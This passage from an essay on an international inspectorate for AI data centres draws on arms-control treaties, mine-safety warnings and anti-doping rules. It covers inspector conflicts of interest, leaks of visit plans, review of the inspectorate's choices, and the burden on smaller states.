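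The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from a challenge inspection team, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). If the United States accused China under the same rule, the team could not include citizens of the two countries that make the most powerful models.

Together, these safeguards can exclude too many qualified inspectors. Scher thinks that only some thousands or tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI. If the inspectorate excludes Americans, Chinese nationals, shareholders and everyone who has worked for the company in question, it may be left with people who can count chips but not read a training log. State A got the same result in the invented case by rejecting specialists one at a time.

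It would be wiser to apply the strictest conflict-of-interest rules to whoever chooses the site and signs the report. A specialist with a conflict can still explain a log to a team leader who has none, especially if a second specialist from a rival company or country is in the room. The inspectorate does not need many people who could build a frontier model, because engineers who run ordinary data centres can spot a job that does not match its description, and there are far more of them.

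### How a warning travels

Since the 1970s, US federal law has forbidden anyone to give advance notice of mine inspections, with a penalty of up to six months in prison. At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, guards at the gate got round the ban by radioing the office when an inspector drove in. The office then telephoned the miners underground, who had time to fix the ventilation or clear away coal dust before the inspector reached them.

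In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators later found that the mine's guards had been using their radios to warn people underground when inspectors arrived, and one of the mine's superintendents went to prison for a conspiracy that included these warnings. The inspectors had kept their visits secret until they reached the gate, but the warnings went out before they could get to the coal face. Inspectors at a data centre would face a similar delay between the gate and the machine hall. A ban on warnings must therefore bind the operator's guards as well as the inspectorate's staff, and it will be hard to enforce without a recording of the guards' radio traffic.

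Foreign inspectors' plans can leak in more ways. A visa clerk, a travel agent, an interpreter, the border police and the host government's liaison office may all hear of a trip before it starts. If 30 people know and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is about 26%, compared with about 5% if only five people know.

The older treaties did little to limit how many people knew about an inspection in advance. Under the test ban treaty, the Director-General must send an inspection request to every member within 24 hours. A state that wants a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty may first ask the Director-General whether his staff are ready to act at once. This helps the accusing state avoid a request that nobody can carry out, but it can also lead staff to start packing before the official timetable begins.

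Most of the remedies are practical. Inspectors who hold long-term visas and live in the host country can visit a site without a visa clerk or travel agent hearing of it. They can also set out at irregular hours on days when no inspection is planned, so that watchers learn to ignore their departures. The host's escorts can follow without knowing the destination, as they did in Iraq. None of this is cheap, because a team in each large country has to be paid whether or not it travels.

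An inspectorate that suspects one of its own staff of tipping off sites could also give each of five officials a different false destination and watch which site began to prepare for a visit. Scher lists sting operations among the ways to catch researchers who join secret projects, and stings might work at least as well on informers.

Anti-doping officials have dealt with a different form of delay, the athlete who is never at home. Top athletes must name a place and a one-hour period for every day of the year when a tester can find them. Three failures within 12 months, such as a missed test or a false address, count as a doping offence, even if every sample is clean. Data-centre staff can delay inspectors by losing a key or waiting for a lawyer. If a treaty treated three slow admissions in a year as a breach, an operator could not keep delaying inspectors at the gate without breaching the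 treaty. Athletes lose a lot of privacy under their rule, but a company would lose much less.

### Who reviews the inspectorate's choices?

Visits chosen by a shared, sealed draw need little further review, because both sides can check the numbers afterwards. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers little guidance on how to review visits that inspectors choose on suspicion. According to the text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the treaty's council judges only the accused and the accuser after a challenge inspection. The treaty does not require it to review the secretariat's conduct, presumably because the accuser picked the site.

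Scher suggests that an international judge, accepted by the host country, approve a warrant before the visit. This might reassure a company that fears harassment, but the judge and her clerks would also know about the visit in advance, and the host country could reject candidates until it got a timid judge.

Reviewing the choice after the visit corrects mistakes more slowly but does not risk the surprise. The inspectorate could write down its reasons for each visit, seal them before the team leaves, and open them to a reviewer a year later, so that it could not invent a better reason once it knew what the team had found. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar review of private evaluators. Reviewers would examine a random selection of assessments, the most important ones, and any that had drawn a credible complaint. An evaluator with serious or repeated failings would get no new work until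 the reviewers had looked into its licence.

Simple statistics can help the reviewers decide where to look. Suppose one company owns 10 of 200 declared sites, and the inspectorate makes 50 visits on suspicion over five years. If it had picked sites at random, it would have visited that company two or three times on average, and the chance of ten or more visits would be about one in 6,000. Ten visits would not prove bias, because the company might have behaved suspiciously, so the reviewers would next compare results. If inspectors found unexplained gaps in the records on half of their visits to other companies but on hardly any visits to this one, the inspectorate had probably been sending teams there on weaker evidence.

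The reviewers need to see the tips that led to visits, which governments will not like. The reviewers should also not report to anyone who chooses sites. The UN's system for auditing its accounts is a workable model: the national audit offices of three member states check them, each for a fixed term. An AI inspectorate could borrow auditors in the same way, preferably from countries without leading AI laboratories. The inspector general's report on Davis-Besse shows that such reviewers can be useful even when they arrive too late to change the decision.

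### Do weaker states carry the burden?

Critics of arms control can fairly cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of unequal treatment. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and they admit inspectors only to civilian plants they have offered. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join. It tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998, and in 2008 it won an exemption from the rules on nuclear trade. A government that expects an AI treaty to work the same way may conclude that it is better off outside.

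This complaint is fairer when made against proposals that give only the United States and China a veto over visits to their own territory than against a random draw. If a site's chance of a visit is proportional to its computing power, and two countries own 80% of the declared total, they will receive about 80% of the visits. States without satellites may gain the most from such a regime, because the inspectors' reports are the only ones they will see.

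The work around a visit is less fairly shared. Each country needs someone available to meet inspectors at any hour of the week, which takes about five full-time staff. That is a trivial expense for a government with 100 large data centres, but it means more than two officials per site for a government with only two. Deadlines cause a similar problem. A large ministry with its own AI specialists could easily answer an accusation within the test ban's 72 hours, but a small one might not find someone who understands the question in that time.

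The inspectorate could pay for several small countries to share a duty office. The same five people could then serve ten governments, but those five would know about every visit to all ten countries.
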